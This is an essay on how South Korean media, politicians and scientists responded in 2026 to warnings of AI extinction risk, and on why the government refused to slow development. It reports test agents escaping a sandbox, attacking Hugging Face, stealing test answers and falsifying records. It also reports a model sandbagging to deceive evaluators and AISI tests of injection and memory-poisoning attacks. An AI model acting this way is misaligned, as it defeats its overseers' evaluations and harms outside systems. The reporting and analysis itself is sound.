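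Choi Hyung-doo, of the opposition People Power Party, was firmer. He told OhmyNews on 1 October that it would be a complete blunder to conclude that South Korea should regulate AI because it is dangerous. He expected AI to paralyse government computer systems and lead to elaborate fraud and disinformation, and he wanted stronger defences against hacking. Paralysed systems could be catastrophic if hospitals or electricity were affected, so he was not dismissing severe risks altogether. But neither politician proposed to lower the computing threshold, raise the fines or give the safety institute a right to test models before release.

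Some people in the safety business wanted the government to do more. Park Ji-hwan, the head of ThinkforBL, a company that checks whether AI is trustworthy, told the Segye Ilbo that officials treated safety as secondary to processors and data centres. He put South Korea about five years behind international standards and contrasted it with Britain, which had 524 companies and 12,572 people working in the field. Park sells these services, so he would benefit if the government took his advice to spend 1% of its hardware investment on them. But he most feared an AI that reaches its goal by means no human expected. That fear is much closer to the loss-of-control argument than most of what companies had told the ministry about the decree.

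## How did extinction risk become headline news in 2026?

Extinction became headline news in South Korea between 8 and 12 September 2026, when OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, a senior colleague publicly agreed with him, and Amodei called for slower development. Korean journalists had reported alarming predictions earlier in the year, but by September they could also point to real incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests. Most of the people they quoted were foreign. Korean scientists joined the debate mainly through columns and interviews, and they disagreed with one another.

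### From hacking to loss of control

Superintelligence was already in the Korean news in January. The national daily Kukmin Ilbo reported on an essay in which Amodei suggested that superintelligence might arrive around 2027 and called it one of the most serious security threats in history. The headline left out "one of" and called it the greatest. The article also cited Harari's warning at Davos about "AI immigrants" that cross borders without visas, but it quoted no Koreans.

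In April the main fear was hacking. A Segye Ilbo column from September, *[설왕설래] 앤트로픽 CEO의 '경고'*, recalled how quickly praise for Anthropic's Claude had turned to alarm that spring. People at a San Francisco conference were saying that Claude had become a religion. Then they learned that the company's new model, Claude Mythos, could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks and governments and write the code to attack them. Governments hurried to check their defences. Such hacking could be catastrophic, since an attack on hospitals or the power grid might kill many people. A criminal with access to Mythos could carry out the attack, so people could fear it without believing that an AI would act against its makers' wishes.

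The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was different because nobody had ordered it. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to Chae's September article for Wikitree, about 700 of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's working systems. They divided the work on a makeshift message board, tried to steal the answers to the test, and falsified records to hide what they had done. In *"10년 내 인류 위협" 잇단 경고…'AI 폭군' 출현 대비해야*, a report for the news agency Newsis, Yoon and Oh (윤 and 오, 2026) added that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full administrator rights.

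OpenAI had weakened the agents' refusals to carry out cyberattacks to measure how dangerous the agents were, so the break-in is not good evidence of what an ordinary chatbot would do. But the agents had damaged a real company's security in pursuit of a test score, which is close to the kind of failure that alignment researchers had predicted. Ha, the management consultant, later argued in Newspim that the main difference from the 2023 pause letter was that the case for slowing down now rested on an incident rather than a hypothesis, and that the people making it worked inside the companies. They also made a more modest request, to build brakes that could be used when necessary.

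OpenAI launched its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Song (송, 2026) reported in *오픈AI, 위험등급 AI '아스트라' 공개…인간 수준 AI 나오나*, published in the daily Seoul Shinmun, that it was the first OpenAI model with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, that it could conceal its reasoning, and that it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to deceive evaluators. OpenAI said it had added monitoring to deal with this. On 8 September a Segye Ilbo columnist, in *[설왕설래] '아스트라'가 연 AGI 시대*, celebrated Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI) but ended with Yoshua Bengio's warning of "ruinous" risk. Korean newspapers were therefore already mentioning the danger the day before the resignation that made it famous, though usually only in a paragraph near the end of an article.

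### Five days in September

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives softened their language for the press but admitted their fear in private.

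Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply made the story much bigger because, unlike a resigning employee who may have a grievance, he still worked at Anthropic, and his job was to find out where its safety methods might fail. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views.

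The next day Hinton defended the 10% estimate on the BBC, though he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. The Segye Ilbo column on Amodei described such a warning from a serving chief executive as exceptional, although Amodei and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They now also wanted the industry to slow down, which was new.

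The timing probably helped as well. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. An OhmyNews essay of 11 September presented this achievement and Coxon's warning as the light and shadow of AI, and reported that 10,000 agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to produce the proof. Readers who had just learned of the proof might well have found it easier to believe that AI could outwit people.

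The essay then compared AI with nuclear weapons, which it called the first weapon able to destroy humanity. States had managed not to use them since 1945, but a clever AI might ignore whatever rules governments agreed on. This difference is real, because nuclear weapons cannot make plans of their own. The essay was less careful about present AI. It described AI firing nuclear weapons without hesitation in simulated wars and treated this as a sign of the same ruthlessness as the Hugging Face break-in, although a model in a simulation may simply be playing the game it was given.

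### How different outlets told the story

Wikitree's headlines are often dramatic, and the one on Chae's (채, 2026) article, *"AI 때문에 2030년까지 인류 멸종 가능성" 경고하며 앤트로픽 퇴사... 일파만파*, was about possible human extinction by 2030. The article itself was surprisingly thorough. Chae explained Hubinger's job, made clear that his figure was a personal estimate, and said that AI could not yet design its own successors without human help. He also reported that Coxon was optimistic about coordination and regarded the July break-in as a "warning shot" that had made an agreement between American laboratories more realistic.

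Chae's later article on three routes to extinction also gave some of the reasoning. For biological weapons, it relied on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research until it is far more capable than people. It then behaves cooperatively while governments give it robots and automated laboratories. Once it can run an economy without humans, it releases a pathogen, because only people could still stop it. This outcome depends on every step succeeding, and the supply of robots is an obvious place to doubt it. Chae also quoted Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, who thought it was pointless to ask for the exact method, since a chimpanzee could not explain how humans might wipe out chimpanzees either.

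Insight, a second popular site, put the 10% figure in its headline, *AI가 10년 안에 인류 죽일 확률 10%?* (Ham 함, 2026). The article contrasted the safety researchers' views with those of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who suggested that talk of AI danger was partly about demand for security products.

Newsis ran a two-part series on the "AGI era" on 12 September. The first part, Oh and Yoon's *90년 묵은 난제도 88시간 만에 '뚝딱'*, opened with the mathematical problem, which it presented as solved. The second appeared an hour later, with a headline about threats to humanity and an "AI tyrant". Its main examples were cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in and attacks by a Chinese-speaking group that had used swarms of Claude agents against about 50 organisations. People chose the targets in the Claude attacks, so that case was misuse, but both examples appeared in a passage about AI running wild. A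 subheading attributed a call for independent testing and emergency shutdown to an "expert" without giving a name.

The Segye Ilbo's round-up of 14 September began with the rogue AI in a *Mission: Impossible* film and quoted five people who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Geoffrey Irving gave the highest estimate, about a 50% chance that superintelligence would kill us. Nobody in the article disagreed with any of them.

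Lee's Segye Ilbo explainer of 25 September was better. Lee told readers that the famous 10% was a judgement expressed as a number, and that people who gave such numbers used different time periods and meant different things by "destruction". He applied the same standard to Huang, who put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and also gave no basis for it. Lee noted that Hinton had told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance was 10–20% within thirty years, and inferred that Hinton now expected the danger sooner. That may be true, but the two estimates do not prove it, because someone who believed that most of the risk fell in the first decade could hold both.

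On the morning of 9 September, before Coxon's resignation, the technology trade site ZDNet Korea published a debate between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the byline AMEET. The subject was the UN human rights chief's call for companies to halt AI development because of existential risk. The chatbots played a technical expert, an ethicist, a business strategist, a human rights lawyer and a sceptic. The ethicist wanted developers of high-risk models to document their data and human controls within 90 days or stop deploying them. The sceptic called this fearmongering, and the technical expert said nobody could meet the deadline. The debate then moved from whether to stop to how a company might prove that a model was safe, and the participants settled on limited trials that the company could quickly reverse.

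The compromise was reasonable, but the debate gave readers little reason to trust it. The business strategist claimed, without a source, that such safety work would take 10–15% of a company's research budget. Language models easily produce plausible figures and tend to move towards agreement. A reporter could instead have interviewed five Koreans who do these jobs.

| Outlet | How it presented the danger | Main voices |
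|---|---|---|
| Wikitree (Chae) | A shocking insider warning, told in detail | Coxon and Hubinger |
| Newsis (Yoon and Oh) | Hacking by agents that escape control | OpenAI and Anthropic reports, Huang, an "expert" |
| Segye Ilbo (Lee) | An uncertain risk in an international race | Hubinger, Hinton, Huang, Trump, science minister Bae |
| OhmyNews (essay) | A second weapon able to destroy humanity | The writer, Coxon and Hubinger |
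| ZDNet Korea (AMEET) | A problem of rules, costs and proof of safety | AI systems playing experts |

The only Korean in Lee's explainer was Bae, who defended the government's decision not to slow down. Lee did not quote an independent Korean scientist, but other journalists did interview Korean experts. SBS's YouTube programme *지식의 발견* interviewed Yoon Sung-roh of Seoul National University, who has studied AI for more than twenty years. SBS used the episode's title to ask why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and to warn that "that day is coming" even if development slows. The programme raised these dangers even though SK Telecom, which builds its own language models, sponsored the production.

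### Kim Dae-shik's ten buttons

Kim Dae-shik, the KAIST professor who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, argued from a thought experiment in a column that month. It begins with two identical buttons. One pays you a trillion won, about $746 million, and the other kills you painfully. He thinks most people would walk away. He then imagines ten buttons, nine that pay the trillion won and one that kills you, your family and every other human being. Kim says no rational person would press one.

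This is an expected-value problem. Let G be the value of the prize, L the size of the loss and p the chance of hitting the fatal button. Pressing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

With two buttons, p is 0.5, so pressing makes sense only if the loss is smaller than the prize. With ten buttons, p is 0.1, and pressing makes sense if the loss is less than nine times the prize. The second gamble has better odds, but Kim makes it worse by raising the loss from one life to about eight billion. No sum of money could be worth a ninth of that, so his conclusion follows easily as long as the prize is money.

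The main benefits Kim describes are almost limitless energy from nuclear fusion, cures for cancer, and treatments that periodically make people young again, rather than money. The calculation is closer when there are lives on both sides. To balance the 800 million expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction, AGI would have to save about 890 million lives in the other 90% of cases. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so an AGI that prevented every death would reach that number in about fifteen years. Pressing the button might be rational for someone who counted only people alive today and believed AGI could do this. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a strong reason to refuse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Pressing it also raises the question of consent, since whoever does so is gambling with everyone else's life.

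Kim's example assumes that the odds are known, since a person can count the ten buttons, but Hubinger's 10% is an opinion. At 1%, refusing would be justified only if the loss were more than 99 times the prize, and at 0.1%, more than 999 times. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any benefit would still refuse, but anyone willing to weigh the two has to argue about the probability, which Kim's example gives no way to estimate.

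He also assumes that nothing happens if one party declines to press the button. In reality, several companies and governments could press it. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else will, one country's refusal lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%. That reduction still means 80 million fewer expected deaths, though a small country may doubt that its refusal would have even this effect.

Kim ends by asking only whether we should stop, "even briefly", before AI begins to decide our fate. A brief pause is easier to defend than a permanent halt. Suppose everyone paused for a year, and AGI would otherwise have prevented every death from the start. The delay would lose up to 54 million expected lives. The pause would save more than that if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. So the case for a short pause depends on what researchers could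 achieve during it. Kim does not discuss this or say who should stop.

The column is more careful than much of the news coverage in some respects. Kim pointed out that OpenAI had commercial reasons to exaggerate, and that independent mathematicians still had to check the Navier–Stokes solution. He was less precise about the break-in, which he said happened during Astra's training between May and July. Yoon and Oh, citing OpenAI's report, wrote that agents built on an internal research model called IM1 broke in while taking a security test.

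### Doubters and jokes

By late September many articles were presenting extinction risk as a dispute between believers and sceptics. Yu (유, 2026), in *"AI 멸망설 10%? 극히 희박"…팔로알토·엔비디아 CEO, 'AI 속도 조절론'에 일침*, reported for the trade site AI Post that Huang and the head of Palo Alto Networks thought a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity was far too high. According to the article, Terminator slogans were hiding real dangers such as swarms of AI agents. Neither executive was a neutral judge, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity. On 29 September Kim Beom-su (김, 2026), in *"AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망" vs "AI는 폭주 안한다"*, contrasted Huang's view with that of 22 AI researchers. In a paper released through a Cambridge University programme, the researchers warned that AI which automates its own development might set off an "intelligence explosion", leading in the extreme case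 to human extinction.

Newsis returned to the subject on 3 October with Oh and Yoon's *"10억명 인류 멸망할 수도"…AI 에이전트 시대의 역습* ("A billion people could perish"). The headline again uses the word 멸망, although about seven billion people would survive. Headline writers were not distinguishing catastrophic from existential risk.

The most prominent Korean sceptic was Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of KAIST. He told Seoul Shinmun in an interview published on 13 October that a *Terminator* situation would not happen and that people should not be too afraid of AI. He thought the slowdown argument combined sincere concern with an attempt by leading companies to "kick away the ladder" before others could catch up. He said countries would create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency if AI ever threatened humanity as nuclear weapons do. He took the fierce competition between developers as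 a sign that AI did not yet pose such a threat.

That last inference is weak, because Coxon complained that people at Anthropic understood the danger and raced anyway for fear that someone else would get there first. The nuclear comparison does not help Lee much either. Governments founded the atomic agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and people might not get a second chance with an uncontrolled superintelligence. Lee also said that products harmful to people would fail safety checks and never reach the market. But the Korean AISI has no power to stop a release, and the July break-in happened during an internal test, before there was any product to check. Lee's strongest point was about motives, since companies can believe in a danger and still profit from rules designed to address it.

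Two professors associated with the same university reached opposite conclusions within a few weeks. Kim Dae-shik wanted a pause, while Lee thought fear would make Koreans hesitate to study and use AI, and that they would then fall behind and lose their jobs. Hankyoreh 21 criticised the American companies on different grounds. In an article of 1 October, it compared them to people who cause a flood and then build an ark only for themselves, and urged governments to use the controls they already had.

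By the end of October, extinction risk was familiar enough for a headline to joke about it. In AI Post's *"10년 뒤 멸망하니 적금 깨고, 암 걸려도 AI가 고쳐준다며 줄담배"*, Jin (진, 2026) described people who cash in their savings because they think the end is near and people who chain-smoke because they think AI will cure their cancer. One was a researcher who had stopped paying into his pension because he saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. Jin recommended looking more calmly at existing threats.

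### Yudkowsky's visit

Eliezer Yudkowsky visited South Korea for the first time to give the keynote at the SBS D Forum on 5 November. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SBS's *SDF 2026, 11월 5일 개최…'초지능' 위험 경고해온 유드코스키 첫 방한* (2026) gave the book's Korean title as *AI, 신의 탄생 인간의 종말*, "AI: the birth of a god, the end of humanity". The broadcaster chose a theme about keeping control of one's own thinking, and its announcement cited scholars' repeated warnings that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity.

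SBS's preview in October introduced Yudkowsky as someone who had once wanted to build intelligence greater than ours. He changed his mind after two decades of work on alignment, and told an interviewer that his mood was the same but his prediction was different. The preview also reported Altman's view that he had done more than anyone to hasten AGI and had influenced the founding of OpenAI.

In Korea, he argued that companies justify racing by saying that somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not, but that they do not know how to give such a system goals that include human welfare. A superintelligence with other goals would want to use the Earth's resources for something else, he said in the speech, and it would not need to hate people to do so. He said that people would lose quickly if they tried to stop it, and that the AI would be the only winner of the race.

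Yudkowsky argued that engineers could not be relied on to notice and correct a badly aligned system. SBS's evening briefing *코앞에 다가온 '죽음의 천사', 룩 업!* reported his claim that AI already understands how humans monitor and evaluate it, and pretends to obey. Such a system might appear to cooperate with alignment work while secretly inserting code to get round its safeguards. He cited the Hugging Face agents, which had exceeded their task and tried to hide that they had done so. He was especially worried that companies were now using AI to improve AI, which would leave both the public and the developers unable to understand the results.

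The break-in supports part of this argument, because it shows that agents can deceive evaluators without anyone telling them to. It does not show that they have lasting goals of their own, or that future systems will pursue a goal that requires removing humanity. The agents seem to have been trying to get a good test result. Yudkowsky would reply that a much more capable system with an equally narrow aim would be just as dangerous, and this is the main point on which he and his critics disagree.

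He called for an international treaty to restrain AI development, modeled on nuclear arms control. SBS's news report stressed the role he saw for South Korea as a supplier of memory chips. He objected to the United States and China, or OpenAI and Anthropic, continuing to blame each other.

None of the other speakers SBS reported on took up Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. Lee Jun-seok of Hanwha Aerospace and Lim Seong-sin of Korea Aerospace Industries, who both develop military AI, said that armies need it to coordinate drones and process information quickly, but insisted that a human must make the final decision. Philipp Koralus, an Oxford philosopher, worried that people would lose the ability to judge for themselves if they left every choice to AI. He proposed systems that suggest useful questions instead of answers. These ideas are sensible if AI does what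 it is told, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will.

The SBS journalist who wrote the briefing gave the most direct reply. The journalist took the warning seriously and compared it to the comet in the film *Don't Look Up*, but could not see how a treaty would work. North Korea had escaped the nuclear non-proliferation regime despite heavy pressure, and software development is much easier to hide than nuclear facilities, which inspectors can at least see. The journalist also doubted that humans would keep the final decision in war, because an army that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that does not. When audience members asked whether the speakers' proposals were realistic, most answers amounted to "I don't know".

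### The warnings continue

On 14 November the Korean press reported on a lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He said an AI accident would be the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He also said that if AI systems took control, people would be as helpless against them as he or his listeners would be against the US military. He called this a problem to solve this year.

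The Segye Ilbo and SBS published nearly identical accounts, with the same quotations in almost the same order, probably because both had rewritten one news agency story. But SBS reported that Christiano saw a very high risk of an AI takeover within three years, while the Segye Ilbo reported that he thought a takeover was likely in that time. The difference matters because someone can regard a 20% chance of disaster as a very high risk without thinking disaster likely. Both outlets reported his admission that no quantitative model can produce the probability, and neither asked a Korean scientist whether he was right.

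On 25 November, an OhmyNews (2026) essay returned to September's extinction argument after another surprising mathematical claim, that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had responded to the claim by saying that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. The essay also cited an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous ever to publish. The essay concluded that extinction was quite possible if things continued this way.

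The essay's central image was of cattle on a feedlot. The economy determines how much beef people buy and therefore when each animal dies, but nobody could explain the financial system to a cow. The writer feared that humans might one day live under AI decisions they understood no better. This is a fear of permanently losing control, so "extinction argument" is a poor name for it. The essay moved too quickly from a proof that people cannot follow to a society that they cannot govern, because mathematicians who do not understand a proof can still refuse to let AI control a power station.

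Public interest therefore lasted for at least eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation, in national newspapers, on television and on popular websites. Individual articles cannot show whether coverage rose or fell in that time. Monthly article counts and search figures would be better evidence, and so would the survey of 2,000 people on AI that SBS and its university partners planned to release at the forum, if it asked about extinction. Coverage did shift from breaking news to explainers, interviews and mockery, and new reporting tended to follow a foreign speaker or an American announcement.

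There were also signs of a more lasting interest. EBS, the public educational broadcaster, began a thirty-part series of lectures on AI on 28 September and planned a five-part documentary for the end of the year. When OhmyNews asked the producer, Jang Hu-yeong, about talk of human extinction, he said that AI might solve humanity's hardest problems or destroy it, and that nobody could know which. He wanted viewers to hear every position. Recording lectures by Russell, Harari and others must have taken months, so EBS had almost certainly decided to give AI this much airtime before Jacob Coxon was known in South Korea.

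## Why did the government refuse to slow AI development?

The South Korean government refused because it thought the country was too far behind the United States and China to slow down. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave this reason on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and the National AI Strategy Council made the same argument at a seminar on 1 October. The opposition's senior member on the parliamentary science committee agreed. But nearly all of the officials' arguments were against South Korea slowing down alone, and they said little about joining an international agreement to slow down, which was closer to what Amodei wanted.

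### "Speed responsibility"

Bae made his argument in a social media post whose title translates as "What AI needs is not pace adjustment but speed responsibility". He first accepted that critics of fast development had a point. According to iNews24, he listed the leading companies' enormous investment race, their use of data, the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI, and disputes over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

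Bae then said that "we cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development", as translated in The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*. He argued that a country that is catching up is in a different position from the leader if it slows down, and that South Korea had to catch up and create new markets at the same time. He expected countries without frontier AI to fall behind in technology, industry and national security. He wanted Korean developers to go beyond language models and build models that understand images and models that turn what they see into physical actions.

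Instead of slowing down, Bae proposed "speed responsibility" (속도책임, *sokdo chaegim*), which means developing AI quickly while strengthening safeguards equally quickly. He compared this to pressing the accelerator boldly in a car with working brakes.

The safeguards Bae had in mind were for fairly familiar problems. Kim Dong-won's report for ZDNet Korea mentions deepfakes, cybersecurity, privacy and changes to jobs. Neither news report describes Bae discussing extinction or loss of control, the dangers that had started the dispute. He promised to keep preparing to apply the AI Basic Act and to press on with the programme to build Korean foundation models, a public AI service, a specialised security model and a new frontier AI project. All but the first involve building AI, though the security model might also work as a safeguard.

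Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea that the government should promote the industry and strengthen safety rules together, after a public debate. Park Ji-hwan, head of ThinkforBL, another Korean AI company, told the outlet that research should continue but that society should decide separately how far to use the results. This conflicts with Bae's call for speed in both research and industrial use.

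Bae repeated the phrase "speed responsibility" on 30 September while chairing a meeting of ministers, so it was no longer just a personal post. OhmyNews quoted him as saying that this was what "South Korea" needed now. The title of his original post was about what "AI" needed, a much broader claim.

### The seminar of 1 October

The Council called its seminar to discuss the slowdown argument. Ha Jung-woo, the Council's vice chair, accepted that AI had become more dangerous and that South Korea needed better safeguards and evaluation. But according to ZDNet Korea, he thought other countries would listen to South Korea about safety only if it could build powerful AI itself. He estimated that the country had risen to about third in the world in its ability to develop frontier AI. ETNews summed up the Council's position as "no slowdown", but speeding up work on verification and control even more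 than development.

Ha's point about influence is plausible, since engineers who build large models usually understand how these models fail. Britain is a partial counterexample, because its AI Security Institute tests leading American models even though the country's best-known developer, Google DeepMind, is American-owned. A government can apparently gain some influence by being good at testing.

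Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, said AI was moving past superintelligence into an age of AI that evolves by itself. He argued that if South Korea slowed down, its gap with the American companies would become permanent and its dependence on them would deepen. He wanted Korean developers to reach self-improving AI first, and then to consider slowing down and adopting safeguards in line with the rest of the world, according to Seo's iNews24 report.

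This would delay the slowdown until after the step that worries its supporters most. Amodei wanted more time because AI that improves itself might advance faster than people can understand or control it. If he is right, slowing down only after building such a system may be too late. Kim's worry about dependence is reasonable, but it doesn't address this objection. His company also sells language models and would lose business if South Korea slowed down.

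The other two speakers in Seo's report were more concerned about safety controls. Choi Dae-sun, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that the law's two existing categories, high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold, could not adequately manage the risks of frontier AI. Such models are becoming more general and less predictable, so a rule based on a single use or a computing threshold will not cover some of the risks. Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while working with other countries.

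If Choi is right that the law does not yet cover frontier risks properly, Bae's efforts to promote AI are further along than his safeguards. But Choi asked for better technical and legal responses, and none of the three news reports quotes anyone at the seminar who wanted South Korea to slow AI development.

### Agreement across party lines

Choi Hyung-doo, the opposition lawmaker who had called AI regulation a "complete blunder", opposed slowing AI development at least as firmly as the minister did. When OhmyNews interviewed him about the extinction argument, he responded by warning about South Korea's own decline. He doubted that the United States and China would agree to slow down because each saw its national future at stake, so he argued that South Korea had to move faster or be overtaken.

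He treated hacking as the urgent danger. His main example was a data breach at the shopping company Coupang, where he said a former security worker could still get into the system from China. He wanted tighter limits on access to personal data and more ethical hackers. He also wanted the agency that protects companies and public bodies to work more closely with the intelligence service, which protects the government. These measures would help against criminals and perhaps against a badly controlled AI agent, but they would do much less about the possibility that people could not correct a superintelligence.

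Choi and the government disagreed about which kinds of AI South Korea should develop quickly. Choi did not think the country could reach the frontier in large language models, though he supported building Korean ones for cultural reasons. He preferred "physical AI", such as robots and factory systems, because Korean industry has manufacturing data from sectors ranging from shipbuilding to semiconductors. Bae also wanted physical AI, but was preparing to spend trillions of won on a frontier model.

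The government and its critics in parliament agreed that South Korea should not slow AI development, but they disagreed about whether it could catch up with the leaders in every kind of AI.

### The catch-up argument

Bae's case, with one unstated step added, goes like this:

1. South Korea is well behind the United States and China in frontier AI.
2. Countries without frontier AI will lose ground in industry and national security.
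3. If South Korea slows down alone, the gap will grow, because the leaders will continue.
4. A slowdown in South Korea alone would do little to reduce the danger from AI.
5. Safeguards can improve quickly enough to keep up with faster development.
6. Therefore, South Korea should develop AI quickly and strengthen safeguards at the same pace.

Only the fourth premise is unstated. Without it, someone could accept that slowing down would have serious disadvantages and still think the extra safety justified them.

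Few dispute the first premise. At a roundtable described in The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*, Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, estimated that the United States had 50% of the world's ability to develop frontier models and China 40%. All other countries shared the remaining 10%, he said, and each claimed to be third. His figures are rough estimates, but they show that even if Ha is right about third place, South Korea could still be far behind.

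The second premise is plausible but vague. Bae admitted in parliament on 23 October that South Korea had no access to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed governments with its hacking ability. This put Korean defenders at a disadvantage, because they could not use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. But getting access to somebody else's model might solve this problem more cheaply than building one. Lee Do-kyung, the head of Bone AI, told the roundtable that South Korea should look for its own strengths, such as manufacturing, instead of competing directly with American frontier developers.

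Lim's shares are most useful for testing the fourth premise. Suppose South Korea has four of the ten points that belong to countries other than the United States and China, which is probably an overestimate. If it halved its work on frontier AI, the world total would fall from 100 to 98, and if it stopped completely, the total would fall to 96. If the United States and China each did a tenth less, the total would fall to 91, more than twice the reduction from South Korea stopping completely.

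Even this calculation probably overstates South Korea's influence on when superintelligence arrives. The date depends mainly on whoever builds it first, and a slowdown in the third-placed country might not delay the leader at all. A Korean slowdown could still reduce the risks from Korean models, such as the risk that one helps a criminal attack a hospital. It might also set an example, though it is hard to see why the United States or China would follow it.

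Every small contributor to a shared danger can reason this way. A Segye Ilbo column on South Korea and the slowdown argument explained why using the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each hopes to benefit from what others do and sees little effect from their own contribution. This is a reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone, though it does not refute the fourth premise.

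The fifth premise is the weakest. Amodei proposed slowing down because he thought safety research could not keep up with AI's capabilities. Bae replied that safeguards should speed up too, but that does not show that they can. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the ruling party's Kim Woo-young described experiments in which the Korean AISI tested defences against three kinds of attack: hiding instructions in an AI's input, altering information it had stored, and planting biases in its memory. Most of the defences failed, and when attackers planted biases, the AI did what they wanted more than 91% of the time, according to Newspim.

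Bae's comparison with a car has the same problem, because brakes are useful only if the driver is sometimes willing to slow down. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to stop if no precaution was good enough, but the news reports on Bae's post mention no test result that would make the government delay a Korean model.

The catch-up argument is therefore fairly strong against South Korea slowing down on its own. It does not justify developing every kind of AI as quickly as possible, or rejecting an agreement under which the leaders in AI also slow down.

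### Slowing alone or slowing together

Korean officials mostly argued against something Amodei had not proposed. He addressed his call to frontier developers and hoped for an agreement that included the United States and China. He also warned that China might come to dominate the world if America held back its AI in the mistaken belief that China was doing the same. OhmyNews reported this warning two weeks before the seminar. Amodei and Bae therefore had much the same view of slowing down unilaterally.

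Several commentators compared the United States and China to the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever China does, the United States has a reason to race, either to avoid falling behind or to gain a lead. China faces the same choice, so both race, although both might be safer if both slowed. They could escape the dilemma only if each could check what the other was doing or had some other reason to hold back.

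In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, former KAIST president Lee Kwang-hyung thought China might have a reason to slow down. He pointed out that the Chinese government cares about social stability as well as catching up, and that an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten that stability. China had also recently published a new framework for keeping AI controllable. Lee saw this as an opportunity for international safety rules. But in October he told Seoul Shinmun that slowing down was not an option for South Korea because competition between the U.S. and China was so fierce.

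An agreement could help a country that is catching up. Suppose the leaders are 20 points ahead of South Korea on some measure of AI capability, and both gain 15 points a year. If South Korea alone slows to 10 points, the gap grows to 25 after a year. If the leaders slow to 10 and South Korea continues at 15, the gap shrinks to 15. Bae's distinction between leaders and pursuers is therefore a reason for South Korea to want the leaders to slow down.

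The terms of a slowdown would determine whether it left South Korea permanently behind. A fixed limit on how powerful any model may be would let South Korea catch up to the limit but never pass it. Kim Sung-hoon's fear of a permanent gap would make more sense if the rules also required expensive tests for smaller models, because large American companies could afford them more easily than Upstage could.

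Bae came closest to discussing an agreement at the hearing on 6 October. Kim Woo-young pointed out that AI has nothing like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and suggested that countries work together. Bae replied that South Korea was in a very favourable position for such discussions, because many countries would sympathise with an approach based on its AI Basic Act. According to Newspim's account, he neither promised to support an international slowdown nor rejected one.

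In the same hearing, he described loss of control more directly than he had in his post. He said an AI given a mission does not stop, and that if someone orders it to attack a website, it will keep looking for a way to do it. He therefore agreed that people need a "kill switch", an emergency control that shuts the system down. He took this danger seriously but still wanted faster development.

### Doubts about the American companies

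Bae also questioned Amodei's credibility. He called Amodei's warning self-contradictory because Anthropic had until recently been scanning second-hand books from around the world to train its models. He suspected that investment costs had begun to burden Amodei as well.

Many Korean journalists had similar suspicions. On 16 September, Seoul Shinmun asked on its front page whether the leaders were kicking away the ladder. In *AI 속도조절론 '세기의 논쟁'… 엔비디아 "가속" MS "통제"*, Min (민, 2026) showed how closely each company's opinion matched its business. Nvidia sells more chips if development speeds up. Microsoft sells AI to offices, so it emphasised control and trust. OpenAI was expected to face computing costs of $750 billion by 2030, and a slower pace would give it longer to earn back what it spent on each model.

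An OhmyNews essay on the companies' "hidden calculations" added that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It argued that a company slowing down alone would fall behind, but that if all of them slowed down together, they would save money and keep their positions. The essay acknowledged that its account of their motives was a guess. It also criticized the companies for not publishing their training data or model weights, which kept outsiders from checking their claims about danger.

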